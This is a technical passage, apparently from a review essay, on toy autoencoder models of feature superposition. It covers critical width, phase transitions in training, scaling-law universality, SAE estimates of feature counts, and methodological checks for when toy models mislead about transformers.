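Guo and colleagues trained toy autoencoders on 10,000 equally important and equally frequent features, with 50 active on average. In narrow networks, the features still split into two groups, one with directions of length about 1 and the other with directions of almost zero length. The two groups merge at the critical width, m*, and wider networks had only one group. Even the narrow networks stored more features than they had dimensions, so superposition begins well below m*.

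The threshold comes from a balance between two errors. In this version of the toy, active features have strengths between 0 and 2, with an average square of 4/3. If the network stores r of the n features, the average loss on each feature is approximately

dropped: (4/3) × E/n

stored: (2/3) × (E/n) × (Er/n) × ln(n/E)/m

The loss on a dropped feature doesn't depend on width, while the loss on a stored feature comes from interference. On average, Er/n of the stored features are active, and each has a squared overlap of about 1/m with any other. The logarithm appears because inactive features far outnumber active ones. To suppress nearly all their false readings, the bias has to be about √(2 ln(n/E)) standard deviations of the interference below zero, or 3.3 in this example. This bias also lowers the true readings, which longer directions can correct on average, but not for unusually weak or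 strong features.

Weighting the two losses by r/n and 1 − r/n and minimizing the total gives

r = n × m/(E ln(n/E))

until r reaches n, which happens at

m* = E ln(n/E)

This is twice the width at which storing or dropping a single feature would give the same loss, because each stored feature also adds interference to all the others. The table follows from these formulas.

| Width ÷ critical width | Share of features stored | Loss, relative to dropping everything |
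|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 25% | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.75 |
| 1 | 100% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 100% | 0.25 |
| 4 | 100% | 0.13 |

The loss falls in a straight line below m* and as 1/m above it. The two pieces meet with the same slope, so only the curvature changes suddenly, and a plot of the loss would show a gentle bend. But in the two-feature example, the graph of the lowest loss has a kink. The results of Cowsik and colleagues also imply that doubling E roughly doubles the loss far below m* and nearly quadruples it far above.

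The trained networks followed these trends. However, the simple formula predicts a constant number of stored features per dimension below m*, whereas in the experiments this number peaked near the transition. The formula's constant factor is even less reliable. For other ranges of strength, the formula for m* has an extra factor that makes the critical width rise as strengths become more varied, but in the trained networks the critical width fell. A numerical version of the theory correctly predicts this fall, so the predicted growth with E and n is more trustworthy than the constant factor.

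### The link to compressed sensing

The expression E ln(n/E) also appears in compressed sensing, the theory of recovering a sparse list of numbers from few measurements. If k of n numbers are nonzero, roughly k ln(n/k) random measurements are enough. The standard method finds the list with the smallest sum of absolute values that fits the measurements, and it fails abruptly once the number of measurements falls below a threshold.

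A toy autoencoder has a weaker decoder than compressed sensing, but training can choose the directions and leave some features out. Storing only half the features makes the task easier because half as many are active at once, which lowers the critical width to m*/2. In the simple formula above, the network always stores the number of features whose critical width equals its actual width. As width shrinks, it therefore loses features a few at a time, whereas compressed sensing with fixed directions fails abruptly.

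### Sudden drops during training

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) studied drops in the loss that occur during training, while the width and the data stay fixed. Its toy model had six features and two dimensions, with exactly one feature active at a time. The paper identified many arrangements of the weights at which the gradient of the loss is zero, including regular polygons with four, five or six corners. Training slows near such an arrangement, so the loss plateaus, then drops when the weights move to the next one. In one common sequence, a square became a pentagon, and the network then learned to output the average value of the sixth feature, which it hadn't stored.

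They compared these drops with transitions in Bayesian learning, which assigns a probability to every possible set of weights. Given N examples, the most probable arrangement is roughly the one with the lowest value of

N × loss + λ ln N + constant

The local learning coefficient, λ, measures complexity, or how precisely the weights have to be set. A hexagon fixes three more numbers than a pentagon (two coordinates of a direction and one bias), which raises λ from 7 to 8.5. The pentagon's simplicity makes it more probable until there are enough examples for the hexagon's lower loss (0.048 rather than 0.069) to outweigh it. The theory predicts the switch at about 600 examples, and Chen and colleagues found it between 600 and 700 when they sampled weights according to their probability.

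But they never saw ordinary training make that switch. The training runs with the most drops in loss ended at the pentagon that outputs an average for the sixth feature, with a loss of 0.062, about 28 per cent above the hexagon's. They conjecture that each drop in training has a matching Bayesian transition, and their analysis supports this for all but two of the drops they recorded, where it was inconclusive. But a Bayesian transition need not have a matching drop in training, so knowing where the best arrangement changes doesn't tell us whether training will reach the new one.

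### Why the transitions would blur

Even the toy's threshold in width is strictly sharp only when E and m are large and both are far smaller than n, because width changes in whole dimensions and a small network can only approximate the corner in the curve. Physicists would also expect large random fluctuations at the transition in an infinite system, but Guo and colleagues found only a mild increase in variation between training runs. The review *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021) notes that physicists who derived sharp transitions for simple learning systems expected more gradual ones in practice. A large language model has thousands of dimensions, so finite size alone would probably blur a transition only slightly.

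Unequal frequencies matter more. When Guo and colleagues made the frequency of the i-th feature proportional to 1/i^0.2, the network stored the rarest features last, which raised the critical width. With an exponent of 2, the lengths of the directions varied continuously from common features to rare ones and no longer formed two groups, so the critical width had no meaning. The transition remained well defined only up to an exponent of about 1. Liu and colleagues measured an exponent close to 1 for tokens, so if the frequencies of other features follow a similar pattern, language models are at the edge of that range.

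Training can also stop before it reaches the best arrangement, as it did with the hexagon. Guo and colleagues trained their networks on fresh data at every step, and the loss levelled off well before training ended. Developers, however, usually stop training a language model while its loss is still falling, so features close to their thresholds may be only partly formed, and models of different widths may have stopped at different distances from their best solutions.

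### How sharp steps add up to a smooth curve

Suppose a thousand households each have a ruler for milk and coffee. Milk always has importance 1, but the importance of coffee, r, is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across households. If a dropped item always reads zero, each household switches abruptly to sharing its ruler when p, the chance of a shortage, falls below 2r/(1 + r). The proportion of households that share is then

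2(1 − p)/(2 − p)

which rises smoothly from 18 per cent at p = 0.9 to 67 per cent at p = 0.5 and 95 per cent at p = 0.1. Someone who saw only the average would find no threshold.

The same thing can happen during training. Suppose feature i adds 1/i² to the loss until time i², when the network learns it all at once. By time t, the network has learned about √t features, and the remaining loss is about 1/√t. Learning the first feature removes 61 per cent of the loss. The tenth removes 9.5 per cent of what is left, the hundredth 1 per cent and the thousandth 0.1 per cent. A plot of the loss would show a few steps at the start and then what looks like a smooth power law.

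*Scaling Laws from Sequential Feature Recovery* (2026) derives a curve of this kind for a layered network that recovers features one after another as the amount of data grows. *Neural Quadratic Forms* (2026) points out that steps can add up to any steadily falling curve, and that they produce a power law when the features themselves follow one. But a single feature doesn't always have a sharp transition. In *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks* (2026), whether it has one depends on the activation function, and with a ReLU there is none.

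A smooth curve is not enough to infer hidden steps. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) shows that gradual learning can produce the same shape. If the loss from each feature decays exponentially, and the rates of decay follow a gamma distribution (a common bell-like curve with a long right tail), the total loss also falls as a power law. To tell the two cases apart, researchers have to examine what makes up the total loss.

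### Looking for steps in training

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, did this by splitting the change in loss by token and by the direction in which the weights moved, then grouping tokens whose losses changed at the same time along the same direction. In a small transformer trained to add three-digit numbers, 97 per cent of the tokens in one group involved carrying a digit. When they grouped tokens by their ordinary loss curves, the best group reached only 51 per cent. They found similar groups in a 40-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. One contained "to" and "from" after the opening clause of a sentence. The group's total loss changed smoothly, but the part along one direction changed suddenly.

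The evidence that these changes are abrupt is mostly visual. Kangaslahti and colleagues date a breakthrough to the moment when a curve accelerates most, but even a gradual curve has such a moment. For each direction, they also discarded the tokens whose loss rose along it. In the English experiment, this removed more than half of the tokens on average. The method is better at finding tokens that depend on a shared skill than at measuring how suddenly the model acquires that skill.

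*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) compares two training runs of BERT, a model that predicts masked words rather than the next one. In the ordinary run, the model's use of short and long contexts improved at about the same time. In the other run, the researchers suppressed a pattern of attention that follows syntax, and the improvements came one after another. The loss then declined smoothly, as a sum of staggered steps would. However, the checkpoints in the ordinary run were further apart at that stage, so its improvements may only seem simultaneous.

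*Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) tracked the features themselves across 32 checkpoints each from Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. It used a crosscoder, a variant of the SAE that fits one list of features to many checkpoints at once, and measured each feature's strength at a checkpoint by the length of its direction. Most features began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000. Some then reached full strength abruptly and others gradually. But the last eight checkpoints were nearly 14,000 steps apart, so a late feature that seems to jump could have grown over thousands of steps.

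Their results also suggest that the loss tracks features less closely in language models than in the toy model. In the toy model, a sudden drop in loss means the arrangement of features has changed. In Pythia, the loss fell rapidly before most features had begun to form, while the model was learning mainly how often single tokens and pairs of tokens occur. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) reports the opposite pattern in transformers that learned useful internal features gradually, with little effect on the loss, and then mastered the whole task suddenly.

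Whether a feature forms abruptly can also depend on what is measured. In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) fitted separate SAEs to seven checkpoints of two Pythia models. Features appeared and disappeared about 40 times faster in the first 1 per cent of training than afterwards. By the end of that early period, the inputs that activated the most persistent features were largely fixed, but the directions of those features kept changing for much of the remaining training. About a third of them were weakly active before training began. The toy model's transitions are changes in a feature's direction and length, so they don't closely match an early, rapid change in which inputs activate a feature.

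### Looking for a threshold in width

There is less evidence on width. Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, report that features for some subjects appear only above a certain model size. But larger models are usually deeper as well as wider, so this threshold may not be due to width.

In *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation*, Sarkar and Deka (2026) trained five "student" models to imitate the predictions of a "teacher", Pythia-410M, which has a width of 1,024. They kept the depth fixed at the teacher's 24 layers. Their theory uses a capacity estimate from compressed sensing, which gives the same critical width, E ln(n/E). An SAE fitted to one of the teacher's middle layers gave about 28,700 features, with 218 active on average, which puts the critical width at about 1,065. The theory predicts that a student narrower than this must drop its least important features,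 and that training cannot remove the resulting loss.

The table shows where each student's loss levelled off, measured as the KL divergence from the teacher's predictions, and how much of that loss Sarkar and Deka attribute to dropped features.

| Student width | Final loss | Attributed to dropped features |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 1.320 | 0.713 |
| 256 | 1.008 | 0.359 |
| 512 | 0.733 | 0.100 |
| 768 | 0.652 | 0.014 |
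| 1,024 | 0.586 | 0.001 |

Narrower students leveled off at higher losses, but every student was below the threshold width of 1,065, so the experiment couldn't show what happens when a model crosses it. Over the widths tested, the loss follows a smooth curve, 11.6/m^0.47 + 0.13, where m is the width.

The widest student has the same architecture as the teacher, so copying the teacher's weights would bring its loss to zero. Its loss of 0.586 must therefore come from incomplete training, on only about 490 million tokens, and not from a shortage of dimensions. Sarkar and Deka treat 0.586 as a fixed baseline for all five students, but narrow students may be harder or easier to train than wide ones. If so, the third column would mix the effects of training with those of width.

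With the baseline included and a scaling factor fitted to the data, their formula matches the five losses almost as well as the smooth curve does. The two predictions would diverge at larger widths. For a student of width 2,048, the smooth curve predicts a loss of 0.45, while the formula predicts about 0.6, because it counts only dropped features and a student that wide would drop none. The toy model of Guo and colleagues predicts a loss between these two, since interference continues to fall as 1/m above the critical width. This test would need care, because a wider student might simply learn faster.

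A more direct test would follow individual features. Simple probes for six broad properties, such as whether a text is in French or contains code, worked about as well on the narrowest student as on the teacher, so the missing features, if there are any, must be finer ones. Sarkar and Deka suggest checking whether each SAE feature disappears abruptly below its own threshold width. That would require many more than five students, closely spaced in width and trained until their losses stop falling. If the features faded gradually instead, the toy model's thresholds would be wrong for single features too, and blurring could not explain the difference.

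## Can the toy model's constants be carried over?

Researchers can't simply copy the constants in the toy model's formulas to a language model, even where the exponents seem to match. The constants depend on the loss, on how strong the features are, and above all on how many features are active at once. Nobody knows that number for a language model.

### Universality

In physics, different systems can share an exponent even when their constants differ. As water heats up in a sealed container, the densities of the liquid and the vapour converge until they are equal at a critical temperature. Just below that temperature, the difference in density shrinks as roughly the 0.33 power of the distance to it. Carbon dioxide has the same exponent, and so do certain magnets as they lose their magnetization. Physicists call this universality, and systems with the same exponents form a universality class.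 But the critical temperature is 374 °C for water and 31 °C for carbon dioxide, and knowing the exponent doesn't help to calculate either.

Liu and Gore argue in their position paper that current language models also form a universality class. Their formula for the loss is

L = c₁/τ^(1/3) + c₂/m + c₃/ℓ + L₀

where τ is training time (the learning rate added up over all steps), m is the width, ℓ is the number of layers and L₀ is the part that no model can remove. To the width and depth terms described earlier, this adds a term for training time, which they attribute to the softmax's slow learning of sharply peaked distributions. On this view, a change of data or architecture affects only the coefficients. For example, they expect mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters, to keep the same exponents but have a different c₃.

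The table shows their fits to two model families. When a model trains on fresh text throughout, training time is roughly proportional to the number of tokens D, so c_D/D^(1/3) can replace the first term.

| | Pythia | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Width coefficient c₂ | 539 ± 52 | 381 ± 8 |
| Depth coefficient c₃ | 7.26 ± 1.11 | 2.98 ± 0.21 |
| Data coefficient c_D | 2,178 ± 421 | 1,084 ± 11 |
| Best width-to-depth ratio | 37 ± 7 | 64 ± 6 |

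In a supporting fit to Chinchilla with the exponents left free, Liu and Gore got 0.87 ± 0.06 for width, 0.97 ± 0.20 for depth and 0.34 ± 0.01 for data. The width exponent is about two standard errors below 1, and the depth exponent is too uncertain to support a firm conclusion.

Both families are ordinary transformers, yet their depth coefficients differ by a factor of 2.4. Liu and Gore call the variation modest given the uncertainties, and suggest that Pythia's large, constant batch size may partly explain its data coefficient. But the data term falls so slowly that a model with twice the coefficient needs eight times as much text to bring the term down to the same value. If constants don't carry over from one language model to another, they are unlikely to carry over from a toy autoencoder.

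The earlier cross-entropy example confirms this. With 50,000 rival tokens, its coefficient of 1/m is at most about 36, however long the unembedding rows are. The fitted width coefficients are 10 to 15 times larger. The gap may come from the example's simplifications, such as leaving out every feature that isn't a token, or something other than superposition may cause most of the width-dependent loss.

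### The best shape for a model

The coefficients have a practical use, because they determine how wide a model should be for its depth. For a fixed number of parameters (about 12m²ℓ), c₂/m + c₃/ℓ is lowest when

m/ℓ = c₂/(2c₃)

The predicted ratio of width to depth is about 64 with the Chinchilla coefficients and 37 with Pythia's, so a model of width 4,096 should have about 64 layers by the first estimate or 110 by the second.

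The choice hardly matters, though, because the loss changes very little near the optimum. Liu and Gore estimate that any ratio from about 20 to 180 raises the reducible loss (the part above L₀) by less than 5 per cent. If the optimum is 64, a ratio of 37 adds only about 3 per cent to the combined loss from width and depth. Several model families have ratios near the predicted optimum, but this is weaker evidence for the formula than it seems, because developers could have chosen quite different shapes without noticing much harm.

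Katta (2024), in *On Implications of Scaling Laws on Feature Superposition*, used this insensitivity to shape to challenge the theory of superposition. Katta compares two transformers with the same number of parameters, one twice as wide as the other and a quarter as deep. Their losses are almost equal, so Katta assumes they have learned the same features. The wider model has half as many dimensions in total across its layers, so each dimension has to hold twice as many features. But in the compressed-sensing formula, the number of features a dimension can hold depends only on how sparse the features are, which is a property of the text. Katta concludes that either superposition within layers is not a complete theory or the two models have different features.

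Liu and Gore's formula favours the second option. With Chinchilla's coefficients and ratios of 23 and 181, the combined loss from width and depth differs by less than 3 per cent between the two models, but width accounts for 85 per cent of this loss in the narrow model and only 41 per cent in the wide one. Two models can therefore have the same loss while making different errors. The compressed-sensing formula also gives an upper limit, and Katta's argument holds only if both models are exactly at that limit.

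### Doubts about universality

Liu and Gore present universality as a hypothesis that needs more verification. They don't know exactly what determines the time coefficient or where one universality class ends and another begins. They also mention preliminary evidence that other classes exist.

If the exponents come from power laws in the data instead, as in the rival account described earlier, the best shape might depend on the kind of text and not reduce to a ratio of two coefficients. Cagnetta and colleagues predict an exponent of 0.14 to 0.19 for the amount of data. Liu and Gore accept that prediction only for early training and put the later exponent closer to one third. For Chinchilla, they cite 0.28 from the original paper and 0.37 from a later reanalysis. Both are well above 0.19, but the difference between them shows how much an exponent can depend on the fit.

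If the exponents are universal, measuring them reveals almost nothing about a particular model's features. Shi and colleagues treat the match in exponents as a reason to test whether interference predicts how the loss changes with width or with the features' statistics. Changing those statistics should change the coefficients. Guo and colleagues suggest inferring the number of features in natural language from the loss and the critical width, which would require a constant that holds outside the toy model.

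### The critical width of a real model

The critical width, like a critical temperature, depends on the details of the system. Guo and colleagues derived a critical width of E ln(n/E) times a prefactor. If the prefactor is 1, the critical width is E ln(n/E).

| Active features (E) | All features (n) | Critical width |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000,000 | about 920 |
| 100 | 10,000,000 | about 1,150 |
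| 1,000 | 10,000,000 | about 9,200 |

A language model of width 4,096 is far above the first two values, so in either case it would represent every feature and its loss from interference would fall as 1/m. The model is below the third value, and in that case it would represent only about 44 per cent of its features under the simple theory. The number of features active at once matters much more than the total number, n, which has little effect because it appears only inside the logarithm.

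The prefactor isn't reliable either. It is 4σ²/(v² + σ²), where v is the average strength of active features and σ is their standard deviation. This equals 1 when strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 2, the main case in the paper. It would be zero if all active features had the same strength, but trained toy models need more width in that case. Even in the main case, with 10,000 features and 50 active, Guo and colleagues report full representation starting at a width of 350, while the formula gives 265. They also expect the critical width to rise if the number of active features varies more between inputs, as it may well in text.

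### Estimates of n and E

The best available estimates come from SAEs, and both numbers depend on how researchers set up the SAE. For their distillation experiment, Sarkar and Deka used one of three SAEs, each with 32,768 hidden units and fitted to a different layer of Pythia-410M (width 1,024). They counted a unit as a feature if it was active more than once in 100,000 cases.

| Layer | Features (n) | Active on average (E) | Estimated critical width |
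|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31,006 | 235 | 1,147 |
| 12 | 28,665 | 218 | 1,065 |
| 16 | 29,169 | 249 | 1,186 |

The three layers agree closely, but all three SAEs had the same size and the same penalty on active units. The counts are 87 to 95 per cent of the maximum possible, 32,768, so they mostly reflect the size of the SAE. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) works on a much larger scale, judging by its title. Ten times as many features with the same E would raise the estimate for layer 12 from 1,065 to about 1,570.

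An error in E would affect the critical width more. For layer 8, the paper's text gives about 7,400 active features, but its table gives 235. With 7,400, the critical width would be about 10,600. Sarkar and Deka take their estimates to mean that even the full model is slightly too narrow for its features, but the estimates exceed its width by only 4 to 16 per cent, which is less than the formula's possible error in the toy model itself.

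Different tools can also give very different densities for the same object. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) fitted two kinds of sparse dictionary, each with 8,192 features, to the rows of Pythia-160M's unembedding matrix at many checkpoints. Separate SAEs for each checkpoint activated 11 to 14 per cent of their features on a typical row, while a single crosscoder for all the checkpoints activated 1.9 to 3.5 per cent. The crosscoder's share of explained variance stayed within 0.1 of the SAEs'. The formula gives a critical width of about 2,000 to 2,300 with the SAE densities and about 620 to 960 with the crosscoder's. The model's actual width is 768. Neither density is an estimate of E, because both describe tokens' rows rather than passages of text, but the same problem applies to activations. A TopK SAE, for example, keeps a fixed number of features for each input, so the researcher chooses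 E.

There may still be a correct dictionary size. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) assumes that every activation vector is an exact sparse combination of directions from a well-behaved dictionary. Under its conditions, any smaller dictionary that still describes every input exactly must use twice as many features on at least one input. A jump in the number of active features could therefore show, in principle, that a dictionary was too small. But SAEs reconstruct activations only approximately, and a jump on one rare input would barely change the average number of active features.

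### What counts as represented

The critical width also depends on how accurately a model has to recover its features. At the critical width of Guo and colleagues, every feature has a direction, but in the simple theory the loss is still half what it would be if the model ignored them all.

In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues keep the toy autoencoder's formula but make each feature either on or off. They also set a stricter standard for recovery, which succeeds only if the output is positive for every active feature and zero for every inactive one.

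The number of features that can be active at once depends on whether recovery has to work for all inputs or only for typical ones. Suppose k features are active and each has an overlap of about 1/√m with the feature being read. In the worst case, all the overlaps have the same sign and add up to k/√m, which is as large as a true reading once k reaches √m. For a typical input, positive and negative overlaps largely cancel, and the total is only about √(k/m). A single reading would therefore allow k to be a fixed fraction of m. But all n readings have to be right, and the overlaps will always cancel less well in a few of them, which reduces the limit to about m/log n.

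The table gives the number of active features for a width of 4,096 and 10 million features, first from these scaling rules alone and then with the constants in the theorems.

| Inputs | Directions | Rule | Constants dropped | With constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | Evenly spread, small overlaps | m/log n | 254 | about 16 at best |
| All | Random | √(m/log n) | 16 | at least 2 |
| All | Equiangular | √m | 64 | 32 |

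For typical inputs, the theorem's limit is

k ≤ m × [1/(8 ln(2n/ε)) − μ/6]

where ε is the allowed chance of failure and μ is the largest overlap. The figure of 16 allows a 10 per cent chance of failure and uses the smallest conceivable μ, about 1/64. Among 10 million random directions, the largest overlap would be about 0.12, which makes the bracket negative, so the theorem guarantees nothing. This doesn't mean that recovery would fail, only that this proof doesn't cover it.

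The theorem for random directions and all inputs is also loose. It places the true limit between 2 and 215, with a probability of at least 90 per cent. The equiangular result is exact, but it describes an arrangement that can't exist at this size, because m dimensions can hold at most m(m + 1)/2 such directions, or about 8.4 million when m is 4,096.

The SAE estimates for Pythia-410M put the model almost at its critical width when the measure is average squared error, but they imply many false activations under this stricter standard. If 218 of 28,665 features were active, each with a strength of 1, and the features had random directions in 1,024 dimensions, interference would have a standard deviation of about 0.46. With a threshold of 0.5, about 4,000 inactive features would wrongly appear active on each input.

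### If every feature must be linearly readable

In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) study how wide a layer must be to recover each of n features from a weighted sum of its activations. The error must stay below a fixed tolerance for every input with at most k active features. They prove that the width must grow at least as fast as k² log(n/k)/log k, and that a width on the order of k² log n is enough. If any decoding procedure is allowed, the required width falls to the compressed-sensing limit of about k log(n/k).

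Suppose 50 of 10 million features are active at once. Ignoring constants, a layer needs a width of about 610 if any decoding procedure is allowed, and somewhere between 7,800 and 40,000 if decoding must be linear. With linear decoding, a layer can still hold exponentially many features, but doubling the number active at once roughly quadruples the width it needs.

Garg and colleagues also show that adding a bias and an activation function to the readout barely helps. The toy autoencoder uses this kind of readout, yet its critical width grows only as E log(n/E), because its loss is an average, which a few badly reconstructed inputs hardly affect. The compressed-sensing limit has the same form, but it covers every sparse input because its decoder is more powerful.

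Linear readout also needs much less width if it only has to work on typical inputs. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, proves that with random directions and no other noise, a width of

m ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2n/δ)

keeps every reading within ε of the true value, with a chance of failure of at most δ. With a width of 4,096, 10 million features and a 10 per cent chance of failure, this allows 26 active features if errors can be as large as 0.5, but only one if they must stay below 0.1. For comparison, the random construction that Garg and colleagues use to cover all inputs allows three at a tolerance of 0.5. Vompa checked the typical case in simulations with up to 4,096 features and 512 dimensions, and a slightly sharper version of the formula predicted rare failures closely.

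Unlike the toy autoencoder, a transformer can read a feature along a different direction from the one it uses to write it, so the number of readable features doesn't depend only on the overlaps between their directions, either. Suppose "cat" has the direction (1, 0) and "happy" has (0.8, 0.6), an overlap of 0.8. Reading "cat" with the weights (1, −1.33) and "happy" with (0, 1.67) recovers both exactly. Garg and colleagues prove that large sets of features can have nearly parallel directions and still be readable, as long as each reading vector is almost perpendicular to the other features' directions. This requires longer vectors, which would amplify any noise. If all the vectors have lengths close to 1, the features' directions must be nearly perpendicular.

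Vompa points out that transformers can decode iteratively, with each step correcting the errors left by the one before. A model that did this could represent more active features than any single linear readout could recover. Standard SAEs rely on such a readout, so they would miss some of those features. Estimates of n and E based on these SAEs would therefore be wrong, and a larger SAE wouldn't fix them.

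## How can one tell when a toy model misleads?

A toy autoencoder misleads about transformers when a difference between the two changes the answer to the question being asked. Many differences are already known, so finding another proves little. Six checks help to tell whether a difference matters, and each comes with a case in which it changed, or should have changed, someone's conclusion. The checks are easier to understand after considering an older question from the philosophy of science, how a model known to be false can explain anything.

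### When a false model still explains

In a lattice gas, particles hop between the points of a hexagonal grid. The model looks unlike any real fluid, but averaging over patches of the grid reproduces many features of real flow, including how momentum varies across a pipe. Batterman and Rice (2014) argue in *Minimal Model Explanations* that such a model explains its target because we have an account of why the details that distinguish the grid from a real fluid make no difference, not because the model resembles the target.

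For fluids, physicists can give that explanation mathematically. They repeatedly replace small blocks of a system with their averages, and systems that end up at the same point belong to one universality class. Liu and Gore borrow this idea for language models. The flow depends on the features that members of a class still share (local interactions, conservation laws and symmetry).

Lange (2015), in *On "Minimal Model Explanations"*, objects that if membership of the same class lets the grid explain the water, it should also let the water explain the grid, which nobody believes. Lange adds that membership is a feature the two share, so this account may amount to the view Batterman and Rice reject, that a model explains its target by sharing the relevant features with it. *Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations* replies that Batterman and Rice want to explain why so many different systems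 behave alike, and that neither the grid nor the water explains the other. *Minimal Models and the Generalized Ontic Conception of Scientific Explanation* (2018) raises a separate doubt about whether the averaging method can answer all of Batterman and Rice's questions by itself.

For toy autoencoders, the worry about shared features seems the most serious. Nobody has an averaging calculation showing that attention, depth and the next-token loss don't affect the result. Without one, the case for the toy rests on the features it shares with a transformer, so somebody has to check that the transformer has those features and that the result depends on them.

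Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann (2016), in *Understanding (With) Toy Models*, separate toy models that belong to a well-confirmed theory from those that stand alone. A model of the Sun with a single planet belongs to Newton's mechanics, and it can explain why the Earth's actual orbit is nearly an ellipse. In Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, which stands alone, agents of two colours live on a grid, and each moves if fewer than about 30 per cent of its neighbours share its colour. The colours soon separate, even though the agents would prefer a mixed city. Reutlinger and colleagues argue that some models of this sort are best read as showing how something could happen. Schelling's model shows that his rule could produce segregation, but not that it did so in Chicago.

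Taken alone, the toy autoencoder's results generally show only how a network could store features. Some results apply to transformers even if the toy model is inaccurate in other ways. For example, the lower bound on squared overlaps is a theorem about any set of directions, so it also holds for directions in a transformer.

Even a good minimal-model explanation would not satisfy some researchers. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) defines mechanistic interpretability as the study of falsifiable explanations that trace the causes of a network's output from end to end. A law that holds for all language models does not provide such an explanation for any particular model.

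### Step 1: name the kind of claim

One can write down the claim, decide which of the five kinds it is, and describe a measurement in a transformer that would refute it. If no measurement could refute it, the claim is not yet about transformers.

One paper can make several claims. Guo and colleagues, for example, predict both an order (frequent features first) and a threshold width, and evidence could count against either one alone. A language model that kept rare features and dropped equally useful common ones would be evidence against the order. The threshold would be in doubt if features faded in gradually at every width, however large the model.

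### Step 2: change one assumption at a time

A researcher can test a toy model's prediction by replacing one part of the toy with its counterpart in a language model and keeping the rest the same. The test could replace squared error with cross-entropy, independent features with correlated ones, the single layer with several, or the ReLU with another nonlinearity. If the prediction no longer holds, it depended on the part that changed, and nobody should expect it to hold in a transformer without a further argument.

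Changing one part of a toy model at a time can mislead when two parts interact. Removing the output ReLU ends superposition in the toy autoencoder trained on squared error, but the compressed-computation network, which has no output ReLU, still shared its neurons when trained on the fourth power of the error. Someone who changed only the nonlinearity would have drawn too strong a conclusion about its role. Testing every combination of two versions of each of four parts requires 16 networks, and toy models take little enough compute to train them all.

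### Step 3: measure something that has learned nothing

One check is to repeat the measurement on random directions or an untrained network. If the result is the same, as with the squared overlaps of random directions, it isn't evidence that training produced what the toy model predicts. The choice of comparison also matters. Abdullah X (2026) found this in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, using a test bed that keeps next-token training but replaces natural text with sequences from a known process.

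The process moves between four hidden states and emits one of six symbols at each step. X kept the rules for moving between states fixed and varied only how clearly the symbols reveal the current state. In the easy version, three of the four states each emit one symbol 72 to 78 per cent of the time. In the hard version, no state emits any symbol more than 25 per cent of the time.

X trained 15 two-layer transformers of width 64, five per version, until each came within 0.02 of the lowest possible loss. X then sorted their activations into four clusters, matched the clusters to the hidden states, and counted how often one cluster followed another. The table shows how far these counts were from the true rules in KL divergence, so lower is better.

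| Version | Trained network | Untrained network | Trained, labels shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.379 |
| Medium | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.355 |
| Hard | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.367 |

In the easy version, the trained network clearly beats the shuffled-label baseline, but the untrained network does almost as well, presumably because each symbol nearly identifies the state and even random weights preserve that information. Training clearly helps only in the medium version.

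Linear probes for belief states, like those in the earlier experiments, had the same problem. In the easy version they explained 92.5 per cent of the variance, but probes on an untrained network had nearly the same error, and probes given only the last four symbols did slightly better.

Interventions gave stronger evidence. X replaced an activation with one from another sequence, taken from either the same cluster or a different one. A replacement from a different cluster changed the prediction more than one from the same cluster, by 0.227 in the easy version, 0.072 in the medium one and only 0.002 in the hard one. Using an SAE left the match to the true rules about the same in the easy version and made it worse in the other two.

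X gave the clustering method the number of states and used the true states to label the clusters, which nobody can do with natural text. Four states also fit easily into 64 dimensions, so these networks did not need superposition. Studying crowding would require sequences that each combine many more processes than the network has room for.

### Step 4: make everything bigger

Testing whether a threshold is sharp requires models of several sizes. Guo and colleagues' threshold is strictly sharp only in a limit, so the natural test is to increase the number of features, the number active and the width together. In the table, one feature in 200 is active at every size, and the critical width comes from their simple formula, E ln(n/E).

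| Features (n) | Active on average (E) | Critical width | Typical variation in the number active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | 26 | 45% |
| 10,000 | 50 | 265 | 14% |
| 100,000 | 500 | 2,650 | 4% |

In the smallest network, one dimension is 4 per cent of the critical width, and some inputs contain several times as many features as others. Both should blur the threshold. If the corner in the curve sharpens as the networks grow, it was rounded because the networks were small. If it stays equally round at every size, there is no sharp threshold to look for in a language model.

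A method can also succeed in a small toy model and fail in a larger one. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested methods for recovering features on synthetic data much like the toy autoencoder's. They used a random matrix to mix sparse features into fewer dimensions, then raised the number of features from 50 to 10,000 while holding constant the number of active features and the ratio of dimensions to features.

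A classical method, which learns a list of directions and solves a new optimization problem for each input, worked well up to about 500 features. At 10,000 features, the average correlation between recovered and true features dropped to about 0.3.

The features were still recoverable. When Barin-Pacela and colleagues supplied the true directions, the same procedure worked well at every size, although the paper gives its lowest correlation as 0.95 in one place and 0.83 in another. Reading the features should even have become easier, because the number of dimensions grew in proportion to the number of features, and compressed sensing needs only logarithmic growth. The difficulty was finding the directions. At 5,000 features, the learned directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.25 with the true ones. SAEs also learned poor directions, and replacing their encoder with the slower procedure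 barely helped.

With 100 features in 47 dimensions, 1,000 examples raised the classical method's correlation from about 0.5 to 0.98, but more data didn't close the gap for SAEs.

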